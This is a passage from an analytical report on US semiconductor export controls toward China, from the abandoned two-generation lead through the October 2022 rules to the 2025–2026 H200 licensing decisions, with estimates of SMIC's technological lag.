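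A former senior Commerce official told Reuters anonymously that the goal had been to keep leading-edge technology from the two companies without needlessly harming other American exports. He considered the approach successful. His description fits the reasoning behind a sliding scale, which is to withhold the newest technology and sell the rest. But he did not say how far behind the companies were meant to stay, and he was defending his own administration's record.

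The technical outcome was less favourable to his view. SMIC produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without EUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), so it had passed the 10-nanometre threshold within two years of the listing. Going by the names of the process generations, its best chips were one generation behind 5-nanometre chips and two behind the 3-nanometre chips then entering production.

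### The DUV immersion gap

SMIC managed this with DUV immersion machines and multi-patterning. A modern 7-nanometre processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours tighter controls. For the dozen or so most critical layers, a factory using DUV has to repeat the exposure two to four times. The institute estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, needs with EUV. Each extra exposure also increases the risk of a defect. Estimates put the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, and the share of usable chips as low as 20 percent.

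The refusal to sell EUV machines therefore imposes a limit that is as much about cost as physics, and a buyer with state support can push against it for a long time. The limit also depends on the supply of DUV machines, which the allied governments have only partly restricted. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, explains that controls bar sales of the most advanced immersion machines to all of China, but bar sales of less advanced ones only to particular companies. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales in 2024.

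From this share, the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China acquired about 90 immersion machines that year, enough for several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. At the institute's maximum of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, 90 machines provide 216 million exposures. That is enough for roughly two million wafers a year if each needs about 100 exposures, or more if simpler machines handle the easier layers. Both wafer figures are upper limits because they assume that the machines never stop and that every buyer uses them for advanced chips. The institute estimates China's actual output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Measuring China's lag in generations leaves out this difference in volume because it compares only the best factories.

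China is also trying to replace the foreign machines. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine, and in December 2025 Reuters reported a Chinese EUV prototype. CNAS notes that the prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030.

Members of Congress have proposed the MATCH Act, which would target the sale and servicing of immersion machines in China. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable. In late November 2026, the Dutch trade minister told parliament that he was working with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop the bill, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs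 on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The United States still needs Dutch cooperation, as it did in 2019, but its legislators are now threatening to act without it.

### How far behind China is now

The best recent measurement comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phone. SMIC made the chip on its N+3 process, which *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) places in the 7-nanometre class. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). TSMC's N6 process, which went into volume production in 2020, fits 107.7 million. SMIC's transistor density in late 2025 was therefore roughly what TSMC had offered five years earlier.

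The gap in energy use is wider. One of Apple's low-power processor cores outperforms the Kirin's largest core by 20 percent on integer calculations while drawing about 1 watt instead of 4.5. It therefore does more than five times the work per watt, although some of the difference comes from Apple's design rather than from how the chips are made. Huxiu reports that SMIC's next process could in theory match TSMC's 5-nanometre density, but would be much harder to achieve than the last one because more layers would need quadruple patterning.

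The number of generations SMIC is behind depends on whether they are counted by name or by density. By name it is three behind, since 5 and 3 nanometres come between its 7 and the leading 2. By density the gap looks much smaller. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 is 38 percent less dense than 18A, Intel's newest process. That makes 18A about 1.6 times as dense, which is less than the factor of about 1.9 that counted as one generation under the rule GAO used in 2002. TSMC's 2-nanometre process is denser than Intel's, so the gap to the state of the art is larger than this comparison suggests. Recent generations have also added far less density than those of 2002 did. An official applying the two-generation aim today would first have to decide how to count generations.

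## Why officials dropped the practice in 2022, and whether their reasons hold

Jake Sullivan rejected the two-generation practice in four sentences of a long speech on technology policy at a Washington think tank on 16 September 2022. He did not discuss how to count generations. His reasons were brief, so the rules that followed three weeks later, and the recollections of people who worked on them, matter as much as the speech.

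### Sullivan's four sentences

According to the White House text, Sullivan wanted to revisit the "longstanding premise" of keeping "relative" advantages in key technologies. He said a sliding scale no longer suited the strategic environment. The United States, he said, needed the largest lead it could get in "foundational" technologies, such as advanced logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, and advanced memory chips, which hold its data.

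Sullivan seems to have used "foundational" to mean that progress in many other fields depends on these chips. Earlier in the speech he had called computing a "force multiplier" and linked it to military modernisation. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it does not show how large the lead should be. Officials could have said the same of chips in 2001, when they thought two generations was enough. The case for a larger lead therefore rests on the changed environment, which Sullivan did not describe in the passage. He did not name China there either, though he later spoke of a competitor that would devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States.

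Sullivan also said that allied export controls earlier that year had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent transfers. The example supports only part of his case. Russia was at war and needed parts, while Sullivan wanted to slow China's large chip industry. Shortages in Russia's army don't show that controls could set back China's chip factories for a decade.

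Sullivan offered no evidence that the old approach had failed. He gave no figure for China's lag and mentioned no sale that he thought had been a mistake.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

BIS put the new aim into regulations on 7 October. The main thresholds below come from CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*.

| Item | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Equipment for logic chips | 16 nanometres and below |
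| Equipment for DRAM (short-term memory) | 18 nanometres and below |
| Equipment for NAND (long-term memory) | 128 layers and above |
| AI chips | 300 trillion operations per second, and 600 gigabytes per second of data exchange with other chips |

The rule applied only to AI chips that reached both figures. The second figure limited the rule to chips that work together in data centres, so China could still buy powerful chips for games consoles.

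The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) adopted a presumption of denial for most exports above these lines. It would instead review case by case any equipment going to factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain allied countries. Commerce had made similar allowances for American-owned plants twenty years earlier. New foreign direct product rules extended the controls to goods made abroad. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support the production of such chips in China, even if they supplied no American goods.

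The threshold for logic chips was fixed at 16 nanometres. It covered that generation and anything finer, so the most advanced uncontrolled generation was 20 to 22 nanometres. The table compares this threshold with a limit that stays two generations behind the state of the art, counting 16/14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres as successive generations.

| State of the art | Newest generation under a two-generation limit | Newest generation under the October 2022 limit | Lag under the October 2022 limit |
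|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (from 2020) | 10 nm | 20–22 nm | 4 generations |
| 3 nm (from 2022) | 7 nm | 20–22 nm | 5 generations |
| 2 nm (from late 2025) | 5 nm | 20–22 nm | 6 generations |

The rule at least doubled the lag in the technology exporters could supply on the day it took effect, and that lag has grown with each new generation. SMIC was already making finer chips than the new limit. CSIS argued that the administration was no longer just keeping China two generations behind, but trying to push its industry below the level it had already reached. SMIC's 14-nanometre plant, for example, lost access to older American equipment as well as the newest.

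BIS gave narrower reasons than Sullivan had. It cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It also said making advanced chips in China would itself be contrary to US interests, which is closer to Sullivan's aim.

### What participants recall

The Wire China, a news magazine, spoke in 2025 to more than two dozen current and former officials. By their account, the decision came well before the speech. Biden's staff had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. They later extended the plan to AI chips, and Biden had approved it by early 2022.

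Several staff members had argued for such controls before they entered government. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Jason Matheny came from CSET, and Chris McGuire came from the AI commission, which had proposed a two-generation lead the year before. Former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

Officials acted when they did partly because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was about to begin full production of its most powerful model, the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 China held military exercises around Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. A former official said the exercises made the work more urgent but that the controls were not a direct response to them.

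Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Their account weakens the Russian example as a reason for the policy, because the controls on Russia can't have inspired a plan that already existed. The results of the Russian controls may still have made officials more confident in the plan.

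*New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) is an interview with a former BIS official, published days after the rules appeared. Wolf, by then a lawyer for many of the affected companies, explained that after the Cold War export controls had concentrated on items with an identifiable link to weapons. In 2018 Congress told agencies to look for "emerging and foundational" technologies that lacked such a link, but did not say what national security meant in that context. Wolf thought Sullivan was the first to give a clear answer, which was that the government would now control commercial technologies several steps removed from any weapon, because modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which in turn require particular machines and skilled people.

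Wolf's history does not fit well with Sullivan's. If earlier controls concerned items with a link to weapons, then their official purpose was not to stay a couple of generations ahead, and three departments had insisted to GAO in 2002 that it was not. But Wolf was describing the formal system, and Sullivan may have been thinking of how officials used it.

These recollections call for some caution. Many of The Wire China's sources were anonymous, and they were looking back three years or more while a new administration bargained away controls they had helped build. They had reason to make the policy seem more deliberate than it was. Their accounts are probably more reliable on dates and on who did what than on motives.

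### Testing four explanations

One explanation is that artificial intelligence made it matter more how many generations old a chip is. An old processor may be good enough for a missile, but AI developers can nearly always use more computation. They get it by combining thousands of chips, so slower chips make the whole system slower. If performance rises with transistor density, by the traditional factor of about 1.93 per generation, a developer with chips two generations old needs about 3.7 times as many to match a rival with the newest chips. A developer with chips six generations old needs about 50 times as many.

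This argument explains the threshold for data exchange between chips well, but it explains the NAND threshold less well, because NAND chips store data and do no calculations. The AI commission's point that each new generation brings smaller gains also counts against the argument. If each generation improved chips by a factor of only 1.3, a developer two generations behind would need 1.7 times as many chips, and one six generations behind about five times as many. Smaller gains make a two-generation lead less valuable, which is a reason to want a longer one, but they also reduce what each extra generation adds. And if many weak chips can replace a few strong ones, a limit on quality achieves little unless the buyer also has trouble getting enough chips.

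One reason BIS gave in the rule was military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. BIS argued that the policy weakened controls on particular uses by making it harder to tell which items were meant for weapons. According to CSIS, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, but the university used shell companies to get around the ban and kept building leading supercomputers with Xeons.

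The risk that China's military could obtain equipment through civilian firms is a strong reason to treat all Chinese buyers alike, but not a reason to keep them any particular number of generations behind. A two-generation limit on every buyer would also stop the military from obtaining newer equipment this way. The risk also doesn't explain why officials acted in 2022, since GAO had reported in 2002 that nobody was checking how Chinese buyers used chipmaking equipment.

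Officials might also have concluded that the old practice was failing, but Sullivan did not mention this, and the officials who spoke to The Wire China stressed the limits of China's chipmaking rather than its progress. Some evidence did point to failure, since GAO had found China only about one generation behind in both its audits and SMIC sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022. CSIS argued that a decade of Chinese progress had shown milder measures to be useless. But even CSIS put SMIC's mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel's. By that estimate China was three generations behind the 5-nanometre state of the art, so an official who believed it would not have thought the practice was failing.

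The participants' accounts better support the point about China's dependence on foreign tools. McGuire recalled that the commission's staff saw a "chokepoint" in the supply chain, and that the first Trump administration had shown that the government had the legal tools to exploit it. CSIS counted four such chokepoints: AI chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment. Waiting gave Chinese firms more time to stockpile, and they were buying far more equipment than they needed in case of new controls. Wolf thought that fear of stockpiling was probably one reason BIS put the rule into effect without first asking for public comments.

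A limited window explains why officials acted in 2022, but not why they wanted a larger lead. It also makes the policy risky, because the controls could lead China to build its own machines sooner. The United States would then have used up its leverage for a shorter lead than it hoped for.

### Critics and defenders

Much of the criticism concerned revenue. Critics argued that Chinese AI chip designers could not match Nvidia because they had too few customers, and that a ban on Nvidia's best chips would send customers to them. CSIS considered this reasoning sound, but only for a ban on chips alone. The October rules also restricted Chinese designers' access to American software and foreign factories, so the designers might gain customers and still have nowhere to make competitive chips.

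Nvidia coped well with the loss. According to The Wire China, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, but the company's revenue there almost tripled, so its total revenue must have grown more than fourfold. Even so, it might have sold more without the controls.

Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, complained that the rules hurt their ability to compete against foreign rivals. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, replied that the United States was willing to go alone as a "down payment" while it talked to its allies. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow, which supports his argument, but they never went as far as Washington wanted. The three governments disagreed about which tools and companies to cover and whether engineers could still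 service machines in China.

Estevez's superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, said in December 2024 that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". That same month, though, she defended pressing allies so that China could not buy the restricted goods from them, so she was not arguing for open sales. In 2023, a year after the administration adopted the goal of the largest possible lead, its officials still disagreed about what that goal required. As they revised the rules, Commerce proposed allowing a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, which Nvidia had modified for China to stay within the 2022 limits, but the White House and three other agencies refused.

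Wolf defended the rules as tailored to advanced computing and saw no sign that their aim was purely economic. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, called the military rationale "a nice lie". He argued that the Chinese military would use AI whatever chips the United States sold, and that the controls were really about economic competition. The disagreement affects how long a control should last. Officials can release a chip once it no longer gives weapons designers much help if the purpose is military, but they have reason to withhold it for as long as Chinese companies would profit from it if the purpose is economic.

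### The return of a relative lead

In 2025 the second Trump administration banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip that Biden's rules had left uncontrolled. In August it reversed the ban in return for a 15 percent cut of the sales. The administration's reasoning followed the logic of a relative lead. Trump called the chip "obsolete", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the highest-end chips had to stay out of China but that this did not mean "cutting everything off".

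Trump also suggested he might allow a version of Nvidia's next-generation B300 with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, pointed out that even with half its performance removed, the chip would outperform the H100. Khan, one of the designers of Biden's controls, said unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy, because Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

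On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 and its AMD equivalent for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips at or below the H200's level. Those chips should include the H100, which officials had hurried to keep out of China in 2022.

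Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of any product to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted these conditions to keep China's computing capability from exceeding US "capabilities or supply capacity". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who now runs BIS, said export controls should "evolve with changes in technology".

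The rule contains no mechanism for a sliding scale, although Kessler's phrase would suit one. Its performance limits are fixed, and it covers only products that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Officials would have to write another rule to allow exports of the next generation. The cap on volume departs from the two-generation practice, which limited how advanced China's equipment could be but not how much China could buy. At the cap, China would receive one H200 for every two that went to American customers, who could also buy newer chips.

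Approvals have far exceeded deliveries. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. The licence tables, dated May 2026, are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

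Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The approvals may not reflect a policy agreed across the government. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

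On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres that serve them now have to identify their users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that senators are considering proposals to let Congress review AI chip licences. Trump met Xi Jinping three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could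 buy under licence, and that there were few Chinese orders.

In late 2026, the United States is pursuing something close to a relative lead in finished AI chips, although the president and his officials adjust it one decision at a time. It has not made the same change for chipmaking equipment. The January rule applied only to finished chips, and in August 2025 the administration had tightened equipment controls by requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to supply their own subsidiaries in China.
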